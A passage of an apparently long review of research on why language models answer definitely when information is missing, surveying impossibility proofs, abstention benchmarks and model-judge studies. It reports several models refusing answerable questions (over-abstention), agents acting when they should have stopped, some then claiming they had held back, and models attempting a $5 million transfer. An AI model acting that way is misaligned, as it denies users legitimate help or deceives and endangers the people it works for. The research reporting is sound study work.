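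### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the broader claim that no architecture, training method or set of training examples could remove every error. They treat a model as a computable function, meaning a program that returns a string of text for every input string. A second function, $f$, gives the one correct reply to every string. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives at least one reply that differs from $f$'s.

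The proof adapts an argument that Georg Cantor used in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List the models in some set (counting each stage of training as a separate model), list all possible questions, and write every model's answers in a table. With three models and yes-or-no questions, the table might begin like this:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
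|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 2 | no | no | **no** |
| Correct answer ($f$) | no | no | yes |

The bottom row reverses the answers on the diagonal, so model 0 is wrong about question 0, model 1 about question 1, and so on. The function $f$ is computable because a program can run model $i$ on question $i$ and return a different answer.

To show that each model makes infinitely many errors, Xu and colleagues choose a correct reply to question $i$ that differs from the replies of all the models from 0 to $i$. Model 5 is then wrong about question 5 and every question after it. (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also states this result, but the printed proof has a slip. It pairs question $k$ with model $k \bmod (k+1)$, which is always model $k$, so it guarantees only one error per model.)

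The theorem is valid, but it relies on an $f$ that Xu and colleagues construct to disagree with the models, and nothing suggests that real facts, such as the right doses for dogs, depend on models' answers in this way. Xu and colleagues also concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. But if a model answers even one question that its training did not cover, some possible $f$ makes that answer wrong, however many other questions it declines. This is close to the problem of induction, which is that no finite set of examples settles what the next case will be.

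Xu and colleagues add that their general theorem does not apply to models that receive information about $f$ from an outside source, such as a database or search engine. Many current chatbots can search the web, so the theorem doesn't cover them in ordinary use.

More practical examples come from tasks that take too long to compute. A list of all 40-letter strings from a two-letter alphabet has more than a trillion entries, and Xu and colleagues note that no existing model has enough computing time for lists that grow this fast with string length. But the request contains all the information needed to answer it, and a model that lacks the computing time could reply that the list is too long.

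*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* extends the argument to questions that no program can answer correctly in every case. The best known is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish running. Suppose a model always answered yes or no and was wrong about only finitely many programs. Someone could list the correct answers for those programs in a table and use the model for the rest. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible in 1936, so a model that always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs. Programmers face a version of this question when they want to know whether a loop will end, though many individual loops are easy to check.

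The paper also derives limits from finite storage and data. A finite model cannot reproduce every possible table of facts, because there are far more large tables than models of a given size. Unrelated facts also take many examples to learn, since knowing one does not help with the others. These limits are closer to the birthday result than to the halting problem, because more storage or data would reduce the errors.

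### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on without end. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth makes infinitely many errors, but users would see an error less than once in a million questions.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that for some ground truth every model errs on infinitely many inputs. But they prove that, with enough correct training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of an error can be made as small as one likes. They conclude that if hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the limit established by the diagonal argument.

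Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses an algorithm that memorises the training examples, repeats the stored reply if it has seen a question before, and otherwise returns an empty string. Very long questions are rare, so with enough data the algorithm will have seen nearly everything that users ask. But it needs an enormous amount of data, since 26 letters and a space can form about $4 \times 10^{28}$ strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this and show that, without assumptions about language, no algorithm could manage with much less. The theorem therefore shows that frequent errors do not follow from the diagonal argument, but it does not predict how rare errors will become.

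Suzuki and colleagues' result also does not remove the $1/k$ limit. They assume that every input has at least one acceptable reply, which depends only on the input. For the owner's message, that reply could be a question about the dog's weight. The algorithm could memorise this question without ever learning the weight.

The theorem also assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training data. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) rejects that assumption because real systems face new tasks and a changing world, so patterns that held in the past may fail. He borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same time every day and still expects to be fed on the day it is slaughtered.

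Xu separates false memorisation, where a model contradicts its own training data, from false generalisation, where it extends a pattern to a case that doesn't fit. Developers could in principle correct every false memorisation, because the training data are finite. Xu regards false generalisation as inevitable. A second model trained to catch these errors would not solve the problem, because it too would have to generalise to unseen cases.

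Xu considers abstention as a remedy but finds it too restrictive if a model abstains on everything outside its memory. A model that knows that $1+1=2$ and that $x \times 2 = x + x$ should not say "I don't know" when someone asks for $1 \times 2$. This is a good reason not to abstain on every new question, but it applies less when a message plainly omits something. The turkey had no sign that its routine would end, but anyone reading the owner's message can see that the weight is missing. Xu notes that his argument also applies to people, and it includes no estimate of how often errors should occur.

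### What abstention costs

Suppose 100 owners ask for a dose and 30 of them leave out the weight. If 25 doses are equally likely in each of those 30 cases, a system that always names a dose will get about 29 of them wrong on average. A system that never names a wrong dose can answer at most 70 owners until it gets more information, so its coverage (the share of questions it answers) is at most 70%.

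*Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) proves that a similar trade-off exists even when no information is missing from the question. The proof covers systems that reply "yes", "no" or "abstain" to every question and always finish. It applies equally to neural networks, hand-written rules and mixtures of the two, because it concerns only inputs and outputs.

His example concerns statements in a formal theory of arithmetic. Let $A$ be the statements that the theory can prove and $B$ those it can disprove. A program can list the members of both sets by working through every possible proof. But logicians showed decades ago that no program that always finishes can put every member of $A$ on one side and every member of $B$ on the other. Such a program therefore cannot answer "yes" to all of $A$ and "no" to all of $B$. If it never gives a wrong answer, it must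 abstain on some statements that the theory can prove or disprove.

A program could instead search for a proof and a disproof side by side and reply once it found either. It would be right about every statement in $A$ and $B$, but it would run forever on statements that have neither.

Imamura stresses that the obstacle does not arise in simpler subjects. For example, an algorithm can settle every question about whole numbers that involves only addition, though a given language model may still get them wrong. He also says that his theorem does not estimate how often real systems hallucinate. It matters here mainly because it shows that adding an "I don't know" option does not make a system both error-free and complete. In arithmetic, asking the user for more information would not help, as it would in the dog's case.

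### Which explanation each result supports

| Result | What causes the errors | How a system can avoid them | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $1/k$ limit | The context leaves several answers open | Abstain or get more information | Missing information |
| Is-It-Valid and once-seen facts (Kalai and colleagues) | The model fits the distribution of its training text | Abstain more often than the training text does | Training |
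| Trigram models (Kalai and colleagues) | The design ignores part of the context | Use a better design | Machinery |
| Diagonal argument (Xu and colleagues) | The truth differs from every listed model's answers | Answer no unseen questions, or use outside information | A limit on all programs |
| Halting problem (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*) | No general method exists | Abstain on some questions | A limit on all programs |
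| Rare errors (Suzuki and colleagues) | Poor or insufficient data, or a poor algorithm | Improve either one | Training |
| Open world (Xu) | New cases break old patterns | Stop generalising | A limit on all learners |

These proofs do little to support the case against the transformer. The only result that depends on a particular design concerns trigram models, and the limits on all programs would apply equally to any replacement for the transformer. Those limits are also the results least relevant to the dog's dose, which takes one multiplication to calculate once the weight is known.

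The $1/k$ limit applies directly to the dog's case, but it restricts only how often a definite answer can be right. The pretraining results come closest to explaining why a model would give a definite answer at all, since a model that fits its training text will give one about as often as the people who wrote that text. This applies to the base model, whose behaviour developers can change afterwards. None of the theorems rules out a model noticing that a message omits the weight and asking for it.

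## Experiments that take information out of the question

To test whether models ask for missing information, researchers take a question that a model can answer, remove something the answer depends on, and count how often the model still gives a definite answer. The original question serves as a control. If the model answers it correctly, ignorance of the subject cannot explain its response to the altered version.

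Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, give this pair:

| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Question | When did the East India Company take control of India? | When did the company take control of India? |
| Context | One sentence, which dates the Company's first foothold in India to 1611. | The same sentence, plus another about Dutch East India Company posts in India at the time. |
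| Expected reply | 1611 | A refusal, because "the company" could be either one |

The pair also shows how hard it is to write an unambiguous test. The context mentions a foothold but not control, and the Company did not rule large parts of India until well over a century later. A careful model might therefore decline to answer the original question too, and the scoring would count that as a mistake.

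Researchers need both versions because a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would handle every altered question perfectly and be useless. They often report two figures:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct abstentions}}{\text{questions that call for abstention}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct abstentions}}{\text{all abstentions}}.$$

Suppose a model receives 100 dosing questions that omit the dog's weight and 100 that include it. If it abstains on 60 of the incomplete questions and 20 of the complete ones, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75% (60 of 80 abstentions). The 20 abstentions on complete questions are over-abstention, meaning the model abstained when it could have answered.

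### AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench, the source of the prednisone example, is a collection of tests by Kirichenko and colleagues. They drew up a shortlist of 82 existing datasets and ended with 20, some of which they adapted themselves. The collection has over 35,000 questions that call for abstention, in six groups:

- questions with no agreed answer
- questions with a false premise
- questions whose answer may have changed since training ended
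- questions whose answer depends on the person asking
- questions whose background omits a needed detail, such as the dog's weight
- questions whose purpose is unclear

The mathematics and science problems came from three well-known tests, with everything before each problem's final question deleted. In an invented example, "A baker makes 40 rolls and sells 25. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?" The deletion is crude, and most people would notice it at once.

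Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama and Qwen. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention. It was right on about 88% of a hand-labelled sample. If it was as likely to miss an abstention as to wrongly report one, its mistakes would make the models look more alike than they are. But the sample contained only replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so it doesn't show whether the judge was as accurate on replies from reasoning models.

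Recall ranged from almost perfect on a set of questions about things nobody knows to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference to average recall, which was about the same for Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Models that solved more of the complete school mathematics problems tended to abstain more often on the incomplete ones, but on questions about recent events the more accurate models abstained less.

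The most useful comparisons for finding the cause keep the network fixed and change only its training. Tülu 3, an open series of models built on Llama 3.1, includes a published copy from each stage of post-training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested these copies against the base model. Training on example answers, and then on human preferences, raised recall in most of the six groups but lowered it for questions with a missing detail, most sharply during the training on examples. A final stage, which rewarded answers that an automatic checker could confirm, lowered recall again.

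Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the example answers included too few questions with missing details. Another factor may be that base models often ramble without settling on an answer, which a judge could mistake for abstention. But the comparisons at later stages are between one assistant and another, and there training alone changed how often the same network abstained.

They then compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants from which developers had made them. DeepSeek R1 Distill started as Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 started as Qwen 2.5 32B. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. The drop appeared even in mathematics and science, where the same training had made the models more accurate. Giving s1.1 more room to reason, from 512 tokens up to 4,096, improved its accuracy but left its recall flat on one set of incomplete problems and lowered it on another.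 (The same experiment with OpenAI's o1 had mixed results.)

In some cases, s1.1 made up the missing number and carried on. The written reasoning contained more expressions of uncertainty than the final answers. However, when the judge also read the reasoning, it counted more abstentions on answerable questions, because models such as s1.1 express doubt about nearly everything. A doubtful phrase in the reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model has detected that a particular piece of information is missing.

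Finally, Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's message) describing the kinds of question on which to abstain. This raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without much loss of precision. The researchers doubt that the prompt fixes the underlying weakness. But the same models abstained on more of the same questions when told to, which shows that some of their failures were not due to a lack of ability.

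These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so AbstentionBench's scores are now mainly of historical interest. The tests that follow include newer ones.

### Exam questions with no right answer

In medicine, premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five models for it. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, and deleted the correct option from 250 of them. The standard instructions let a model abstain if no option was appropriate, and the cautious instructions also required it to abstain unless it was highly confident in one of the options. The table gives the share of altered questions on which each model still picked an option.

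| Model | Standard instructions | Cautious instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% |

Results were similar on questions from African medical schools, where the rates under standard instructions ranged from 53% to 82%. Grok 3 improved most under the cautious instructions but also got fewer of the unaltered questions right. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on average.

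*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) used 500 questions from MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams, and replaced the correct option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 37%, Mistral-7B 24%, GPT-5 19% and LLaMA-3-8B 16%. Each question had four options, so a model that picked at random would have chosen it 25% of the time, more often than Mistral-7B, GPT-5 or LLaMA-3-8B did.

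The models also had to state how confident they were. Mistral-7B chose a wrong option with at least 80% confidence on 76% of the questions, and GPT-5 did so on 19%. (The figures for LLaMA-3-8B are inconsistent, because its reported rate of confident errors is higher than its overall error rate.) Removing the correct option lowered GPT-5's average confidence from 81% to 69%, even though it seldom abstained.

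Stated confidence could also differ greatly from the model's token probabilities. LLaMA-3-8B's stated confidence was 97% on average, but the probability of the option it chose was only 28%, barely above the 25% of an even split between four options.

In a separate test, Tahermazandarani and colleagues left the questions intact and added warnings, the strongest of which said that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis. Accuracy and confidence barely changed. They interpret this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but the questions still contained everything needed to answer them, so the unchanged confidence was arguably justified.

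### What a deleted option measures

Deleting the right option leaves all the clinical information in place, including the patient's symptoms, history and test results, so a doctor could still make the diagnosis. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, the case still supports exactly one answer, $|F(c,q)| = 1$, but the exam no longer lists it.

The answer options in *When Confidence Fails* affect how to interpret its scores. If the model could otherwise have answered a question, "insufficient information" was false, so the model had to choose between three wrong answers and a false description of the question. Handler and colleagues' instructions avoid this problem because they let a model abstain if no option was appropriate.

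The wording of an option can affect how often a model chooses it. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option with one of three phrases and tested 17 models. On the same difficult real cases from a medical journal, GPT-5.2 chose the replacement just over 50% of the time when it read "None of the Above", 25% when it read "I don't know" and 20% when it read "I need assistance". When "I don't know" and "None of the Above" were both offered, GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time.

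Guo and colleagues suspect that models avoid options that give them less authority, and they blame training on human preferences. A simpler explanation for part of the difference may be that a model can work out what the doctor should do next, and the list omits it. In that case "None of the Above" is true and "I don't know" is not. That doesn't excuse the wrong answers, which GPT-5.2 still gave nearly half the time with the most favourable wording. But the experiment cannot distinguish reluctance to admit ignorance from a correct judgement that the case is solvable.

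*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) compares how often eight recent models abstain on unaltered questions and on versions where a wrong answer replaces the correct one. On the unaltered questions, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. ChatGPT Astra had the largest rise, 11 points, to about 74%. That 74% alone would overstate how well it notices a missing answer, because it would have abstained on most of those questions anyway.

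Two further results suggest that models respond strongly to the form of an exam. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that offering an explicit option to abstain increased abstention far more than altering the medical question did. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedQAbstain, a test that replaces the correct answer with an "I abstain" option. The instructions present abstaining as a decision that affects patients' safety. State-of-the-art models rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the options.

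When the question is hidden, a model has no clinical evidence to misread. It answers because the layout prompts it to, much as a student used to exams might pick the option that looks most likely. Tahermazandarani and colleagues similarly suggest that models answer because they have learned mostly from tasks that have a correct answer. Deleted-option tests are therefore better evidence of how readily models accept a question as posed than of how they respond when a patient leaves out a symptom.

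### Health questions that lack context

Handler and colleagues' study includes a more direct test of missing clinical information, using HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. The doctors had marked 181 conversations as lacking needed context but low in risk, and 180 as lacking context and possibly urgent. On the low-risk conversations, the share of replies that committed too early ranged from 73% for GPT-5.4 to 96% for DeepSeek R1. On the urgent ones, it ranged from 5% to 36%.

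Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to signs of danger but overlook missing context when a case seems harmless. This comparison is unclear because the two kinds of question were scored differently. A reply to a low-risk question failed if it answered without seeking clarification, whereas a reply to an urgent question failed if it gave advice without directing the patient to suitable care. A model could therefore pass the urgent test by recommending a hospital visit without detecting that any information was missing.

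The low-risk criterion is also strict. When a patient described recurring hand tremors, Grok 3 listed possible causes, gave interim advice and recommended a follow-up visit. Handler and colleagues cite this reply as an example of premature closure, although it resembles the partial answers that Wen and colleagues place between a full answer and a refusal. Under the standard instructions, models also had to give "a clear, direct" response. So the 73% to 96% range shows that models seldom asked questions, but it does not show that they named a single diagnosis that often.

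An instruction to express uncertainty when information was lacking reduced premature closure by 4 to 8 percentage points across all 861 HealthBench questions in the study. Where the context was sufficient, the models asked for clarification or referred the patient elsewhere in 3.5% of cases, with or without the instruction. GPT-5.4 judged the replies, including its own, though a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, largely agreed with it.

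### Flawed documents

Many chatbots answer from documents retrieved by a search engine, and those documents may lack the needed fact or contradict one another. To test how models handle such problems, Muhamed and colleagues started with 100 questions paired with a single passage and 100 with several documents. They had language models introduce six kinds of flaw: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, false premises, the wrong level of detail, and questions that ask for an opinion when the passage supplies only facts. Each flaw came in three strengths, and the mildest was supposed to leave the question answerable.

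Altered questions were kept only if every checker model approved them, which left about 3,100. A human expert then approved 93% of a sample from the single-passage set and 88% of a sample from the other set.

When the flaw was missing information, models answered anyway 12% of the time on average with a single passage and 57% with several documents. More documents may offer more material that looks like an answer. But the two sets also contain different questions, so the number of documents may not explain the whole difference.

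Although the rate was low with a single passage, models answered only 66% of the questions in that set that remained answerable. In the set with several documents, they answered 54% of the answerable questions. GPT-4o missed only 4% of the single-passage questions that it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. Some of these refusals concerned ambiguities that the context resolved, such as what "bank" meant in a question about finance.

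RefusalBench also required a model to give the right reason for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest with a single passage (73%), and DeepSeek R1 scored highest with several documents (47%). These scores understate how often models abstained, because many refused but gave the wrong reason. In one type of case, for example, the question asks for a city's average income, but the passage gives only two people's salaries. Muhamed and colleagues expect the label "wrong level of detail" for such cases, but in the single-passage set, models replied "missing information" to 82% of them, which is a reasonable description.

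The effect of model size was less uniform here than in AbstentionBench. Llama 3.1 correctly refused about three times as often with 70 billion parameters as with 8 billion, but the rate for Qwen models stayed below 17% at every size. Adding preference training to training on examples raised the OLMo models' scores by about 3 percentage points on average. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for up to 4,096 more tokens changed its score by less than one point.

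*LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which also tests answering from documents, shows the same trade-off. Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on every task in which the documents contradicted each other, while many other models relied on only one document. But Claude Sonnet 4 also abstained on 26% of the questions it had enough information to answer, compared with about 7% for GPT-5.

### Agents that should not act

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task, so it can commit to a choice by acting as well as by answering. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Some agents left the user with no flight because they cancelled the original before checking for a seat, then found that none was available and reported the problem.

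Liu and colleagues used language models to automatically generate 263 pairs of tasks, along with simulated systems for them such as email, file storage and banking. Three people each checked a sample of 100 pairs and rated at least 94% of them as well designed. In one version of each pair, the agent should do the task. The other version changes one thing, such as a detail in the request, a stored record or an available tool, so that the agent should refuse or ask. An agent scores a point only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that ignores the content and acts at random can score at most 25%.

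Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%, and the average was 46%. The two leaders had different weaknesses:

| Model | Acted correctly | Abstained correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 44% |
| Average of 17 models | 81% | 59% |

The tasks that omitted a needed detail most resemble the question about the dog, and models handled both versions of these correctly about half the time. They did better when they lacked a suitable tool (67%) and worst when records contradicted each other (28%). They were no more careful when a mistake would change something. They abstained correctly on 59% of tasks that involved an action, such as sending money, and on 62% of tasks that only required a report.

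The failures varied in seriousness. In 18% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent took no harmful action but never told the user why it had stopped. In 20% it went ahead, and in nearly 3% it went ahead and then claimed to have held back. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

In some tasks, the warning signs appeared only while the agent was working, for example in a file it opened. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, a tool had returned the relevant information before the agent went ahead. Most of these failures therefore cannot be explained by the agent not looking, but it may not have recognised the information as a warning.

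These results suggest that better task performance does not automatically bring better abstention. Newer Claude and Gemini models abstained more reliably than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more tasks and abstained less reliably. All of these models are transformers, so the broad design of the network does not determine whether abstention improves or worsens. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of training.

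### Recent models that abstain too much

By late 2026, some models had become very good at choosing an explicit option to abstain. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested agents that answer questions about changes in land from four decades of satellite images. The agents could answer "insufficient evidence" to any question, and this was the right answer in 36 of each model's runs. Ten models chose it in at least 30 of those runs. Other questions required the agent to recognise something in the images or compute a figure, and abstaining on those was usually a mistake.

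| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient | Abstained on recognition questions | Abstained on computable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 | 5% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 | 39% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 of 36 | 40% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 | 0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol show that a model can recognise insufficient evidence without refusing everything else. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score is less impressive given its other results. When it abstained on recognition questions, it had typically made only two tool calls and had usually not looked at an image, so its judgement that the evidence was insufficient was usually unsupported too.

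Offering the option makes a difference for agents too. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave Claude models scientific data to analyse, withdrew the data in some runs, and compared runs with and without an option to state that the data were insufficient. A measure of how far the results responded to the withdrawal rose from 0.25 to 0.44 when the option was present. The models evidently had some ability to respond to the missing data that they did not use without the option. *EarthRecord* always offered the option, but real users rarely do, so its high scores are an uncertain guide to how often the same models would stop to ask a dog's weight.

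### Missing knowledge is a different test

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, may seem to measure the same thing. Its questions are complete, however. What is missing is a fact that the model has not learned, as with the birthday that DeepSeek-V3 invented. The test counts how often a model guesses when it cannot give the correct answer:

$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{abstentions}}.$$

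Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the combined number of wrong answers and abstentions, not the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that gave 80 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 10 abstentions would have a rate of 50%, although only one in nine of its answers was wrong. A model that abstained on every question would have a rate of 0%.

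The rate also reflects only how a model handles gaps in its own memory, so a low rate does not show that the model would notice a weight missing from the question.

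## Tests of models that grade and assess other work

In several of the experiments above, language models graded the replies. Researchers call a model in this role a model judge. Like the models it grades, a model judge can give a definite verdict without enough information to support one.

According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a language model acting as a judge receives the item to assess (a single text, a pair or a longer list), the criteria and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a score, ranking or label, sometimes with an explanation or suggestions for improvement. If its instructions allow only "safe" or "unsafe", it will nearly always choose one, even when the item doesn't contain enough information to decide.

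Developers also use judges' verdicts as rewards when they train other models. A judge that rates an invented answer above a justified "I don't know" could therefore lead those models to invent answers.

### A verdict that depends on the user

Suppose a user asks "Is coffee good for you?" and a judge has to choose between two replies. One describes coffee's antioxidants and its effect on alertness, and the other is mostly about blood pressure. A judge that sees only the question has good reason to choose the first, because it answers the question more directly. If the judge then learns that the user has hypertension, the second reply becomes the better choice.

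A judge may also not know the correct answer to an exam question, or whether a violent passage is for a news report or a children's story. It may not know which rules apply, since a policy in one country may forbid requests about alcohol that are acceptable elsewhere.

The coffee question comes from *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which took 1,881 questions that three models had all marked as needing more context and used models to write follow-up questions and answers about each user. Judges then compared replies with and without seeing these details. The table gives the majority verdicts on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which both wrote their replies without the details.

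| Judges | What they saw | Preferred GPT-4o | Preferred Gemini | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | question only | 39% | 53% | 8% |
| Models | question and user's details | 54% | 46% | 0.3% |
| People | question only | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| People | question and user's details | 41% | 51% | 9% |

The extra details reversed the model judges' ranking but hardly changed the human one. The people rated only 100 questions per condition, so their figures are less precise. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that model judges check whether a reply meets each stated requirement, which magnifies small differences. The experiment shows that a ranking can depend on what the judge knows about the user, but it doesn't show that the ranking with more details is correct.

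### Recognising a justified refusal

A chatbot that answers from documents should refuse when they don't contain the answer. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judge models credit such refusals. Its benchmark has 2,000 pairs of replies, each with a question and a source text. The judge picks the better reply by checking, in order, whether a refusal was justified, which reply is more faithful to the text, which is more complete and which is more concise. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, and scored only if it was right both times, so random choices would score 25%.

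The best of 20 models, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%. It scored 84% at picking the more faithful of two answers to a question, but only 15% at picking the more concise of two equally good ones. The order in which the answers were shown explains only some of its errors, because o1 picked the wrong answer in both orders on about 32% of the pairs.

Two sets of 250 pairs, each pair containing a refusal and a definite answer, are directly relevant to missing information. In one set the source text supported the answer, and in the other it didn't and the answer was made up.

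| Judge | Chose the supported answer | Chose the justified refusal |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96% | 48% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 92% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 42% |
| The same model after reasoning training | 90% | 50% |
| SFRJudge 70B, a specialised judge | 88% | 32% |
| Skywork 70B, a specialised judge | 82% | 11% |

The judges were given the source text, so they could have checked that it lacked the answer. Xu and colleagues suspect that training models as judges accidentally teaches them to prefer more substantive replies. Llama 3.1 70B, a general assistant, chose the justified refusal 48% of the time, more often than any of the 11 specialised judges.

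In AbstentionBench, reasoning training lowered abstention on average, but in this test the reasoning version of Llama 3.3 70B recognised justified refusals slightly more often than the original. A model may therefore get better at recognising justified refusals in the work it assesses while abstaining less often itself.

These judges are now old, and o1 dates from 2024. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a strong commercial judge scored between 62% and 87% across public benchmarks. But those benchmarks use different tasks and scoring rules, so the figures don't show whether newer judges are better at recognising justified refusals.

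### New facts and new rules

A judge that lacks a fact needs someone to supply it. If it has the fact and ignores it, supplying more won't help. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, ran experiments that help to separate these two problems. They tested 13 models as safety judges:

- seven general models from large developers: GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Qwen3 235B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-OSS 20B
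- three from the Canadian company Cohere: Command A, Command R and the small Tiny Aya
- three that developers had trained specifically to classify content as safe or unsafe: Llama Guard 4, Nemotron Safety Guard and GPT-OSS-safeguard

Each judge read a user's message and a safety policy, and had to answer "safe" or "unsafe". The policy covered five subjects, such as self-harm and misinformation, and treated neutral information about most of them as safe. Alloula and colleagues then changed either the facts or the policy and measured how many of the $N$ verdicts changed:

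$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\text{new verdict}_i \neq \text{old verdict}_i\}.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the verdict on message $i$ changed and 0 if it didn't.

One test varied the facts given to the judges, using 194 English messages that contained slang or references from after July 2024, close to the end of many judges' training data. Annotators had written a short explanation of each unfamiliar term, for example that "Bombakhalas" means something crazy that is about to finish. The judges were scored on F1, which combines precision and recall, here for the verdict "unsafe". Adding the explanation raised their average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. Explanations of unrelated terms made no notable difference, so the improvement was not simply an effect of extra text.

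A second set had 779 messages in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, about half of which required local knowledge. Explanations gave no consistent benefit on this set, and the judges kept more than 70% of their verdicts. This is limited evidence that the judges resist new information, because the explanations never changed which verdict was correct, and a judge that was already right should have kept its verdict. Alloula and colleagues think most of the judges had already learned the regional terms. In both sets, judges changed their verdicts more often on messages containing rare words.

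Changing the rules produced clearer evidence that judges ignore information. Under one altered policy, every mention of self-harm was safe and all sexual content was unsafe. Under another, any mention of the five subjects was unsafe, so even "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" broke the rules. On the 779 messages, these policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. Removing the original policy had almost no effect on their accuracy, which suggests that they were applying a standard learned in training.

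The judges could follow an unfamiliar rule when it didn't conflict with that standard. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, most judges correctly classified over 95% of a set of sports texts and other harmless texts. But when the same rule required them to call harmful messages safe, the Claude models and Tiny Aya misclassified 15% to 45% of those messages.

Alloula and colleagues also replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 2" and "category 1", keeping the definitions the same. With these labels, the altered policies changed more than twice as many verdicts, so a failure to understand the rules cannot explain all of the earlier resistance. But changing more verdicts did not always make them more accurate. Under the self-harm and sexual content policy, accuracy on the 779 messages (averaged over the two classes) rose from 58% to 68%. Under the stricter policy, it rose only from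 54% to 56%, and when judges assessed chatbots' replies to those messages, it fell from 68% to 49%.

A company with an unusual policy therefore has to do more than write the policy into the prompt. It also has to test the judge on cases where its rules differ from common ones, and choose another judge if adding the policy doesn't change the verdicts. GPT-5.2 was among the judges that adapted most, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among those that adapted least. Some resistance may be deliberate, because a safety judge that accepted any policy would be easier to misuse.

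None of the judges had the option to answer "cannot tell". Alloula and colleagues designed the slang messages so that nobody could assess them without knowing the term, so a judge without the explanation had to guess. Malaviya and colleagues provide the nearest evidence on whether judges would use such an option, because they let judges call a tie. When the judges knew the user's details, the majority verdict was a tie in under 1% of cases for models and 9% to 20% for people. But calling a tie means judging two replies equally good, so a judge might avoid ties and still admit that it lacks information.

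### A judge with the official answers

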